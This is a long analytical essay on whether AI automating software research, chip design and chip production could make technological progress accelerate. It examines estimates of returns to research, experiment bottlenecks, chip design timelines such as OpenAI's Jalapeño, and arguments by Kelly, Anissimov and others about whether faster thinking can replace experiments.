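The figure for software is the lowest because estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The figure for chip technology is higher because it is based on the historical ratio of about 5. Chip production gets the highest figure because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives a ratio of 1 even without better robots. Any improvement in the robots' design would raise the ratio. Scarce raw materials could lower it, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

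These numbers are judgements that Forethought calls very rough. They leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower. They also don't measure how fast progress would be, which depends on the time lags too. A loop that includes factory construction could be almost certain to accelerate and still take years to become noticeable.

Two loops can accelerate together even if neither would alone. Suppose AI does all hardware and software research, and the amount of research is proportional to hardware performance times software efficiency. Suppose also that each doubling of research brings 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.6 doublings of hardware performance. Either gain alone would allow less than one further doubling of research, but the gains multiply, so together they allow 1.3 doublings and progress accelerates.

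### What hardware adds after software

Forethought's probabilities imply that hardware matters most if the software loop is weak. Assuming that adding a loop never prevents acceleration, the 75% for software and chip technology includes the 50% of cases in which software alone is enough. So progress accelerates in half of the remaining cases once AI also takes over chip research, and in four fifths of them once it takes over chip production too.

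A weak software loop also amplifies improvements in hardware. Suppose software has a returns ratio of 0.8. Chips that are twice as fast let AI do twice as much research, which eventually brings 0.8 doublings of software efficiency. The more efficient software makes more research possible, which brings another 0.64 doublings, and so on. The series 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … adds up to five, so one doubling of hardware performance has the effect of five. But if chips improve at a steady percentage rate, growth is faster but still steady. In this case, growth can accelerate only if AI makes chips improve faster.

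Software and hardware have separate limits, so better chips could keep adding computing power after large software improvements run out. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the feedback loops outside software may take five to 20 years instead of a few months, but calls the case for acceleration "more robust than most people realise".

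Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled research in several sectors whose discoveries help one another, and whose output pays for further research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. By Ord's theorem, a singularity can happen only if the model has no fixed minimum generation time, so six years is probably too short for a process that includes chip factories. The simulation still suggests that AI could make a large difference by taking over even a small part of the work outside software.

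### Whether software can run ahead on fixed hardware

A software intelligence explosion can come before a hardware one only if researchers keep making discoveries with roughly the computers they already have. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* names two main obstacles. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI may take months. The paper argues that there are plausible ways around both.

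AI research labor would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text, each roughly the length of a short word) a day, and that a model generates about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a workday. At those rates, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ only thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's.

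But the AI researchers would need computers for their experiments too. Sceptics argue that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will improve a large model, so researchers have to test them. Better planning would save some computing power, but once every experiment was as efficient as possible, more researchers wouldn't help. As the easy ideas ran out, each further advance would take more experiments, and progress on fixed hardware would slow.

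Economists express this with a formula for combining two inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the computing power for experiments, L is the amount of thinking, and α is the weight on computing power. The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the pace has a ceiling no matter how much thinking is available. The table shows how much faster progress becomes when K stays fixed and α is ½.

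| ρ | With 1,000 times as much thinking | With 100,000 times as much | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0 | 32 | 316 | none |

A study of US manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4, which sceptics have used as a guide to AI research. If they are right, progress could never become six times as fast without more computing power. This ceiling is proportional to the computing power, K. Hardware would then be the binding constraint, and software could advance only a little way ahead of it.

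### The evidence on experiments

Whitfill and Wu got opposite results for four AI companies because they counted computing power in two ways. At these companies, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily replace employees with computing, they should have shifted strongly towards computing. In the simpler version of the model, they did, using about 2.6% more computing per employee for every 1% fall in its relative price. The 2.6 is the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity above 1 means that the inputs replace each other easily and that progress has no ceiling. The elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ), so an elasticity of 1 corresponds to ρ = 0.

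The other version counts only experiments close in size to the company's largest training run. The largest runs grew so quickly that these experiments became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra thinking would be useless without extra experiments.

The effect of the returns ratio, r, depends on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, r needs no adjustment. If it is exactly 1, r has to be multiplied by labour's share of research input, the correction that lowered the estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* to below 1. If it is below 1, progress on fixed hardware can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

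The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for the computing power used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments per company never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

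Much depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones. If researchers can predict the result of a large training run from one a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability as fixed, but AI researchers might improve it. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson says a key question is whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

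Some important improvements are hard to recognize in small models. Chan and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains in large training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such innovations may account for much of the measured progress in software. But it also argues that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software was improving, and that correcting this makes an explosion seem more likely.

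Davidson answered the sceptics in an April 2025 note for Forethought. The economic estimates of ρ come from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but an explosion could change it by several orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe what happens when companies hire more workers, not when the workers become cleverer or think faster. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so more experiments can run on the same hardware.

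A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson responds that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips, yet software progress has not slowed. This is a good point. But if much of that progress came from methods that work best in large models, it may have continued because training runs kept growing, which they would stop doing on fixed hardware.

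Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, an explosion could get well under way before limited computing power slowed it much. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) by five orders of magnitude in less than a year. At the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year, that increase would take five years. His estimate is consistent with the 50% in Forethought's March paper, which was the chance of any acceleration at all.

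### Estimates from 2026

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, separates two kinds of progress in software. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A software explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the overall pace of research, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of computers has to cover more and more tasks.

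Tadepalli estimates a returns ratio of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both ratios were above 1 in 49% of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

In 37% of the cases, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Better chips could help most in these cases, because faster computers let AI do more research, just as more efficient software does. They might also help with capability, since, by Tadepalli's account, about half of the recent growth in the length of tasks AI can complete came from more computing power rather than better software.

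The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it doesn't address the sceptics' main objection. The estimate for efficiency divides the growth in efficiency, 0.92 a year, by the growth in research staff, 0.86 a year, which gives a ratio of 1.07 (on this scale, 0.69 is a doubling every year). Using Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.15 for growth in all research inputs at OpenAI, including computing power, would lower the ratio to 0.8.

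METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists several possible bottlenecks in its note *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), including data, experiments and the computing power for training and running models. METR finds overwhelming evidence for none of them and can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration". Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers a different limit, that very many researchers can't all work usefully at the same time.

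Software could probably advance much faster on existing computers than it does now, but nobody has shown that it could keep accelerating for long. If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, better chips would remove it only if companies spent the extra computing power on experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a company that enlarges its training runs in proportion to its computing power can't run any more large experiments than before.

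### Gradual and bumpy scenarios

In Forethought's gradual scenario, AI-driven progress doesn't accelerate until robots also build the chip factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, because factories take so long to build, and eventually becomes extremely fast. By Forethought's probabilities, acceleration depends on chip production in only about 15% of cases (90% minus 75%).

The bumpy scenario starts with a rapid software explosion that slows after about three orders of magnitude of effective compute. That is roughly three years of progress at the recent rate, or one jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Progress then accelerates again, slowly at first, because of better chip technology and perhaps greater chip production. This scenario could occur if experiments became a bottleneck only after large software gains. Forethought also describes a rapid scenario, in which software improves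 by six orders of magnitude or more within months. AI then improves chip-making so much that progress never noticeably slows.

These scenarios would distribute power differently. The owners of the most AI chips and the best algorithms would control a software explosion. These owners are mostly in the United States, and a single company might get very far ahead. Once further progress depended on new chip technology, companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence, because each country has an important part of the supply chain. Mining, construction and energy companies would matter too if progress depended on building many more factories. Forethought expects this to favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia.

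In the gradual scenario, power would therefore be spread widely from the start. In the bumpy one, a few AI companies would hold most of it at first, and it would then shift towards the chip-makers. But the chip-makers could withhold only new chips and equipment, so the leading companies would keep the computers they already had. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. If three orders of magnitude were enough for that, the chip-makers' influence might come too late to prevent it.

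## How short a generation of hardware can become

If a software explosion runs short of computing power, further progress has to wait for new chips. The wait depends on the generation time. By Ord's theorem, any fixed minimum for this time rules out a singularity, but a shorter minimum would let the loop run faster.

### One turn of the loop

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) estimate in *Design Conductor 2.0* that designing a leading-edge chip takes hundreds of engineers 18 to 36 months and costs over $400 million. They work for Verkor, which builds AI agents for chip design, so they have some interest in making the usual process look slow. But HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* gives a similar time of two to three years.

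The work starts with the architecture. Engineers decide which calculations the chip should do fastest, how much memory it needs and how its parts exchange data. They then describe the circuits in a programming language for hardware.

Verification, in which engineers simulate the chip on existing computers to find errors, continues almost until the end of the design. Engineers can't fix a finished chip with a software update, and a new set of masks, the patterned plates that lithography machines use, costs an estimated $30 million or more for TSMC's N2 process. Verification often takes over half of total spending. At NVIDIA, thousands of engineers use billions of hours of computing a year to test their designs, according to Electronic Specifier's *Industry’s first fully autonomous AI chip design engineer*.

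Physical layout turns the description into exact positions for the circuits and wires. The blogger haran2001 estimates in *Cognitive Agents for the Next Era of Silicon* that this stage takes three to five months. The stages overlap because a signal that arrives too late in the finished layout can force engineers to change the circuits and verify them again. Design ends with tape-out, when the company sends the layout to the factory.

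Companies rarely publish dates for what happens after tape-out, but we know several for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom to run language models, not to train them. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that tape-out was in November 2025 and that by late August 2026 the team had worked with actual chips for three months. Making the masks, processing the wafers and packaging the chips therefore took about six months. OpenAI plans to start using the chip at the end of 2026 (*Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*, 2026). Shan and colleagues expect production to rise during 2027, with most of the chips coming near the end of that year.

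| Stage of Jalapeño | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, architecture, verification and layout | mid-2024 to November 2025 | 16 |
| Masks, wafers and packaging | November 2025 to about May 2026 | 6 |
| Testing, software and preparation for use | about May to December 2026 | 7 |
| Increasing production | 2027 | 12 |

The total is about 41 months. The ends of the last two rows are plans, and plans for new chips often slip.

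Installation can add more time if the chips need a new data centre, but new chips can also replace old ones in an existing data centre. OpenAI designed Jalapeño to do as much work as possible per watt because, as Shan and colleagues explain, its data centres' power supply limits it more than money or floor space does. A more efficient chip gives such a company more computing speed without new construction.

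Chip companies also work on several generations at once. By August 2026, OpenAI's second chip was well into development and work on its third had begun. New chips may thus come out every year even though each takes more than three years. This schedule doesn't shorten the generation time, because a chip that arrives in 2027 can't help with design work that engineers finished in 2026 and can only speed up the work that remains.

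### New processes, factories and lithography

OpenAI could start designing straight away because TSMC had already developed the manufacturing process, a version of its 3nm technology. Developing a new process takes longer. TSMC's N2 and its next full generation, A14, are about three years apart, and each probably takes longer than that to develop, since TSMC works on several processes in parallel.

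Much of this time goes into experiments. Engineers change a step, run test wafers through the factory, measure the result and decide what to change next. If they need ten such rounds in sequence and each takes three months, the process takes two and a half years, however quickly they analyse the measurements.

Building a factory takes years, and Ord suggests that replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography could take decades. Researchers began working on this technology in the 1980s, and the first phones with chips made this way went on sale in 2019.

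These slow cycles limit what the faster ones can achieve. Jalapeño and NVIDIA's Rubin use the same generation of TSMC technology and have main dies of similar size. According to Shan and colleagues, Jalapeño performs 13.4 quadrillion low-precision operations a second at 700 watts, and a Rubin die performs 17.5 quadrillion at 900 to 1,150 watts. Jalapeño's performance per watt is therefore between about equal to Rubin's and a quarter better, so two separate teams got similar amounts of raw arithmetic out of the same process. Designers can still gain a lot by moving data less, which was OpenAI's main aim, but a loop that improves only designs would probably run out of large gains after a few generations.

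### What AI has done in chip design

Google's AlphaChip automates one part of the layout, the placement of a chip's large blocks, such as memories. It places them one at a time on an empty grid. A program then estimates how long and how crowded the wires will be and how densely the parts are packed. Lower values earn AlphaChip a higher reward, so it learns better placements by trial and error. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the original 2020 paper, compared its placements with ones that a human team had refined over several weeks. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip takes hours. Google used AlphaChip's layouts in three successive generations of its AI chips, called TPUs.

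Other researchers doubt that AlphaChip is better than older methods. The main alternative is simulated annealing, in which a program makes random changes to a placement and gradually stops accepting those that make it worse. A 2022 study at Google found that a good version of simulated annealing outperformed AlphaChip, and a team at the University of California, San Diego, reached similar conclusions in 2023. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who helped to create AlphaChip, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the 2023 tests were unfair because the testers had not trained AlphaChip on other chips first, had given it far less computing power than Google had, and had stopped its training too early.

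Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) have since revised their work in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* to address these objections. They started from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, used about ten times as many programs as before to collect experience, doubled the recommended training length and added 7nm test chips. Simulated annealing and human experts still did better, with much less computing. Google had not fully released its data and code by November 2025, so nobody outside the company could check the results for its own chips.

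The critics now have the better evidence on public test cases, though AlphaChip may do better on TPU blocks after training on many similar ones. The dispute matters little for the generation time, because even if Google is right, AlphaChip saves weeks or months in a process that takes years.

A newer Google system, AlphaEvolve, writes and improves programs using Gemini models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes a circuit, produced by the system, that Google built into its next generation of TPUs. According to the website Live in the Future, the change removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, called it an example of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies", which describes the hardware loop well. A better circuit doesn't make the chip arrive sooner, but AlphaEvolve has saved time on other work. In two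 days, it found better rules for which data a cache (a small, fast memory) should discard, a job that had previously taken people months.

AI agents can now take a small processor through every stage of design. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent a 219-word specification. The agent proposed an architecture, wrote the circuit description and tests, and compared the processor's behaviour with that of a reference simulator. When the two differed, it looked for the cause. In one case, the processor was still executing instructions that it should have discarded after a jump. After 12 hours, the agent had a complete layout for a processor about as fast as an Intel Celeron from 2011. The processor exists only as a layout, because the agent designed it for an academic model of a 7nm manufacturing process.

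Two months later, the same team's next version handled tasks 80 times as large. On 24 March 2026, Google had announced a method for compressing the working memory of language models. Starting from the paper on this method, the agents designed an accelerator for it in about 80 hours. Krishna and colleagues published the design, which has 5,129 arithmetic units, on 7 May. The team had too few servers for full verification, so the agents could simulate a complete language model only with very short texts.

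This kind of work no longer requires a company. In *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*, Hsu took a similar simple processor to a finished layout using a single workstation and a consumer subscription to an AI model.

All of these designs are tiny compared with a leading AI chip. Krishna and colleagues' accelerator would cover about 6 square millimetres in a 16nm process. Jalapeño's main die covers over 800 square millimetres, about the most a lithography machine can print, and is made in a much denser process. The agents also started from clear specifications and had reference software to check their work against, which makes verification easier.

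### AI companies and their own chips

OpenAI used its own models in developing Jalapeño, a chip of that size. According to OpenAI (2026), the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, probably the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind. The 16 months in the table also include hiring the team and the earliest design work. Both figures are shorter than the usual 18 to 36 months.

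It is hard to tell how much of this was due to AI, because no second team built the same chip without it. According to All About Circuits, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that how much the models shortened the work "was very surprising to us". OpenAI also credits Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers. Shan and colleagues also cite heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and an excellent team, which didn't have to keep the chip compatible with older software.

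AI's effect on the chip itself is easier to measure. OpenAI reports that AI reduced the area of the chip's matrix units by 10%, which leaves room for about 11% more of them in the same area, and the area of another type of arithmetic unit by 8%. AI has also written faster software. For selected parts of one language model, its programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as those written by human experts. Software gains like these raise computing speed without a new generation of hardware.

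Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI still depends on NVIDIA and others for training new models. This dependence matters less for the hardware loop than one might expect, because AI systems doing research think by running models that have already been trained. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was also looking to start designing its own chips.

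### If design took no time at all

Krishna and colleagues warn that agents which handle only some of the design steps will "fall prey to Amdahl's law". Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. If a share s of the time speeds up by a factor of k, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − s + s/k).

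The same formula applies to a whole generation of hardware. Design took 16 of Jalapeño's 41 months, so s is about 0.39. If AI did all the design work ten times as fast, a generation would take 26.6 months and the loop would run 1.54 times as fast. If AI did it instantly, a generation would take 25 months and the loop would run 1.64 times as fast. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the first tenfold speed-up.

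The result depends on how long design takes now and when we count a generation as finished. The last two rows of the table combine the usual design times with Jalapeño's later stages.

| | Design (months) | Later stages (months) | Speed-up if design takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño, until first use | 16 | 13 | 2.2 |
| Jalapeño, until most chips arrive | 16 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 18-month design | 18 | 25 | 1.7 |
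| 36-month design | 36 | 25 | 2.4 |

So AI that did nothing but design chips would make the loop about twice as fast, but only once. If 13 months of every turn in Yudkowsky's series stay fixed, computing speed grows 128-fold in ten years, compared with 32-fold at the old pace. If only the six months for masks, wafers and packaging stay fixed, it grows about 16,000-fold. Shortening the physical stages therefore affects the outcome far more than any further improvement in design.

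The calculation leaves out an important benefit of fast design. AI designers could spend the same 16 months trying thousands of alternatives to make each generation better, instead of finishing sooner. Cheap design would also make it worthwhile to build specialized chips for uses too small to justify $400 million today. Both would increase the gain from each cycle without shortening the cycle.

### Shortening the physical stages

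Forethought thinks the delays could shrink during an intelligence explosion, because AI would improve the technology behind them and look for quicker ways to build factories. This is a good reply to the calculation above, which assumes that AI doesn't shorten 25 months of the work. If AI designed chips instantly and also halved those 25 months, the loop would run 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require all the later stages to fit into about four months.

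Increasing production is probably the easiest stage to shorten. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that the first chips were due to be in use by the end of 2026, with large volumes the year after. Production takes that long to increase largely because a new product has to share factories, memory chips and packaging lines with other customers. A company that had reserved enough capacity in existing factories could move faster, and it could use the first few thousand chips for research immediately.

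Testing and software took seven months in the plan, and AI is already speeding up the software. OpenAI used its coding agent to get three language models running well on the chip within two months, though they were not in its original plan. Reliability tests are harder to speed up. Manufacturers commonly run sample chips hot for a thousand hours, about six weeks, to find faults that would otherwise appear only after years of use. A company in a race might start using its chips before the tests end and accept that some will fail.

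Better verification can save time in the factory too. If engineers find a serious error after tape-out, they have to correct the design, make new masks and send wafers through the whole process again. AI that caught such errors earlier would save months of manufacturing. Verification is also one of the few stages that directly benefit from faster computers, since it consists mostly of simulation. But larger chips need more simulation, which uses up some of the gain.

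The six months for masks, wafers and packaging are harder to shorten. The factory can't start on one layer of a chip until the layer below it is ready, and each layer needs chemical reactions, heating and cooling that take a certain time. Extra machines let a factory process more wafers at once, but each wafer still has to go through the same sequence. But wafers spend much of their time waiting for a free machine, and factories already rush urgent batches through. With enough spare machines, the minimum is probably weeks rather than months, but unlikely to be days.

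Developing a new manufacturing process takes many rounds of experiments, so these weeks add up. Faster computers can help by replacing some test wafers with simulations. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations run several times as fast. If better simulation cut the ten rounds in the earlier example to four, and each took one month instead of three, the experiments would take four months instead of thirty. This example is hypothetical, but it shows that thinking can shorten process development a lot by making each experiment more informative. Engineers would still need the final rounds to confirm on real wafers that the process works and to raise the yield.

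It is harder to judge how quickly factories and lithography machines could be built. Robots could work on a factory around the clock while other robots prepare whole sections elsewhere. But concrete needs time to harden, and crews have to install and adjust equipment in a certain order after someone has made it. Construction might take months instead of years, though nobody has built a leading-edge chip factory that quickly. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography might not take decades, as the original did, because part of that delay came from uncertain funding and failed ideas. Someone would still have to build and test a series of large, extremely precise machines.

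One way to avoid manufacturing altogether is to use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits people can rearrange after it leaves the factory. Krishna and colleagues mapped their accelerator onto one. A new design could be in use within days, but it would run slower than on a dedicated chip. Another of their designs, for encryption, handles over 100 billion bits a second on an FPGA and, in simulation, over 400 billion on a dedicated 7nm chip. Rearranging the circuits also doesn't improve the underlying silicon, so this method allows very fast cycles of the feedback loop only until designers have found the best arrangement.

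For new designs on an existing process, a generation of three or four months seems conceivable if companies have spare factory capacity and are willing to take risks. That would be roughly ten times as fast as Jalapeño's, and if each generation brought a doubling, it would already amount to an explosion. But the doublings are doubtful, because the existing process would soon limit them. The pace would then depend mainly on how quickly researchers could develop new processes, which would in turn depend on how many experiments they needed.

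## Whether faster computing produces knowledge faster

In Moravec's equations, computers that run ten times as fast add to knowledge ten times as fast (W' = V). This can hold for chip research as a whole only if engineers spend very little time waiting for experiments, or if more thinking can replace most experiments.

### A fast researcher in a slow world

Hutter considers what happens when an agent speeds up, when its surroundings do, and when both do. If both speed up equally, nothing changes for the agent. People in a simulated world would not notice if someone moved the whole simulation to a faster computer, but by an outside clock they would make discoveries faster, in proportion to the computer's speed. Yudkowsky's imaginary Intel is an example, since its robots and instruments speed up along with the uploaded engineers.

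If only the agent speeds up, the world seems to it to slow down. For an engineer who thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human, a three-month experiment would seem to last 250 years. She could spend that time reviewing every earlier measurement and planning the next experiment in extreme detail, but she would get only one new result. Hutter expects such an agent to make better decisions because it can think more about each observation. He also suspects, less confidently, that there is a limit to how much it can do with so little information.

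She could experiment in a simulation instead, which would speed up with her. But Hutter notes that discovering new physics would be harder or even impossible in a virtual world. A simulated wafer obeys the equations programmers gave it. Engineers can use it to work out what known physics implies, which is often very useful, but not to find an effect the equations leave out.

Hutter also argues that speeding up a program does not necessarily make it more intelligent, since it may just give the same answers sooner. Faster answers are enough for the hardware loop, but many AI programs also give better answers when they have more computing power. A chess program, for example, plays better when it examines ten times as many positions before each move. Hutter concludes that speed and intelligence are hard to separate clearly, so faster hardware might improve the quality of research as well as its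 pace.

### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the best-known version of the objection from experiments in *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008). "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that nobody could work out how the human body ages by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Researchers can simulate a cell and speed up the simulation, but they have to test it against real cells, which faster computers don't speed up.

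Faster thinking could have sped up some work in physics but not all of it. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, immediately explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier. He could have got that far sooner if he had thought faster. But thinking faster would not have changed the date of the 1919 solar eclipse, when astronomers first tested the theory's prediction about the bending of starlight.

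Kelly denies that discoveries would come instantly after the arrival of a smarter-than-human AI, but he hopes that they would come significantly faster. The hardware loop doesn't require instant discoveries. The size of the speedup matters, though, and Kelly doesn't estimate whether "significantly" means twice as fast or a hundred times.

### How thinking can save experiments

Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI, replied to Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He argues that people often fail to use the knowledge they already have. The ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but nobody flew one until 1783. People ground lenses some 2,700 years ago, yet the microscope wasn't invented until the modern era. He adds that a better thinker can manage with less data. In one study, half the participants recognized Napoleon in a portrait of only 6 by 7 pixels.

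These examples show that some discoveries were held up by a missing idea rather than a missing measurement. But Anissimov picked them with hindsight, so they don't show how common such cases are. Chip companies have also spent decades paying thousands of engineers to look for overlooked ideas.

He also argues that researchers could run experiments faster, use less material, run more at once and choose them better. Robots in drug research already test 1,536 compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. Anissimov thinks a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand.

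A simple formula separates these savings from the effect of faster thinking. Suppose a project needs n rounds of experiments, one after another. Each round takes a time a for thinking, at human speed, and a time b for the experiment itself. If the researchers think V times as fast as humans, the project takes

T = n(a/V + b).

As V rises, T falls towards nb but never below it. Kelly objects that b is large. Anissimov's proposals reduce n and b.

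Running experiments in parallel reduces n but requires more tests in total. Suppose engineers want to find the highest temperature at which a new layer survives, among 1,000 possible settings, and each test shows only whether the layer survived. With one test per round, they can halve the remaining range each time and finish in ten rounds, using ten tests. With nine tests per round, they can divide the range by ten each time and finish in three rounds, using 27 tests.

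| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time at three months a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 months |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 9 months |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 6 months |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 3 months |

Compared with the slowest method, running not quite three times as many tests cuts the time by 70%, but finishing in a single round takes a hundred times as many. If better theory narrows the 1,000 settings to ten, nine tests in one round are enough. But manufacturing steps affect one another, and six settings with ten possible values each have a million combinations. Engineers can't test them all, so they depend heavily on theory and simulation, and on learning from one round before they plan the next.

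### Loosemore and Goertzel on the bottlenecks

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel go through Sandberg's list of possible bottlenecks. They define an explosion as a rise to 100 or 1,000 times human intelligence, which could consist largely of faster thinking. At 1,000 times, they say, an AI scientist could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

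They acknowledge that slow experiments could hold back research. For example, an AI studying a chip fabrication method might have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow. It might also find a clever small experiment that gives the same information sooner, but nobody can tell in advance which experiments allow this. They then argue that research today is short of scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories were also already running experiments as fast as possible. They write that companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, not that natural processes are too slow.

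This is a good argument that experiments could go faster than they do now, but it gives no reason to think they could go even ten times faster, let alone 1,000. Companies' complaints are also weak evidence, because people complain about whatever is currently holding them up. If thinking took much less time, companies might complain instead about how long physical processes take.

Loosemore and Goertzel are less worried about the other bottlenecks. If the AI's software is too complicated to improve, the AI can develop faster hardware instead. Limited bandwidth between AI systems should matter little, since research splits into many separate problems. Bandwidth inside a single system could be a more serious limit if every part of its working memory had to connect to every other part. But signals in the brain are so slow, with about a millisecond between them, that a similar machine could run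 much faster before bandwidth or the speed of light limited it. They expect a race between governments to provide the funding. These arguments make faster thinking look plausible, but they don't show that experiments could be done any faster.

### Problems that outgrow the computer

Even research that consists entirely of computation may not speed up in proportion to V. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who gives computational chemistry as an example. A dollar buys trillions of times as much computing power as it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard because the computation required grows much faster than the size of the molecule. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, it grows as the square of the size.

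Jones's equation shows how much that matters. Suppose research speeds up only as V^a, where Moravec assumes a = 1. Then a replaces λ in the equation, and the loop accelerates if a is larger than β, which is about 0.2 for Moore's law. Now suppose, rather arbitrarily, that the pace of research is proportional to the size of the largest system researchers can simulate.

| How the work grows with size N | Gain in size from a computer 1,000 times as fast | a | Does the loop accelerate? |
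|---|---|---|---|
| N | 1,000 times | 1 | yes |
| N² | 32 times | 0.5 | yes |
| N³ | 10 times | 0.33 | yes |
| N⁷ | 2.7 times | 0.14 | no |
| 2^N | 10 more units | below any positive number | no |

So the premise can be quite wrong without stopping the loop. The work can grow with almost the fifth power of the size before acceleration disappears. But faster growth is realistic, since the work grows with the seventh power in one of the methods chemists trust most for accurate results.

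Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such growth rates usually apply to exact, general solutions, which people seldom need. For example, finding the shortest route through many cities is extremely hard, but programmers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. Researchers can also use specialized methods, redesign the problem or buy more computers.

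Protein folding, one of Naam's own examples, supports Branwen on this. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins well without simulating every atom. But AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, so it doesn't refute Kelly.

### Mathematics and the laboratory in 2026

Mathematics comes close to Hutter's case in which the agent and its surroundings speed up together. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so faster computers speed up the testing of ideas as well as the thinking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an internal model had produced. Li and colleagues report that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Many, but not all, have proofs that a computer can check. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error.

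The release shows that computing can produce new knowledge in bulk when results are easy to check. It doesn't show that the amount of knowledge is proportional to computing speed, since that would require comparing the output of different amounts of computing. The number of manuscripts also gives little indication of how much each one adds.

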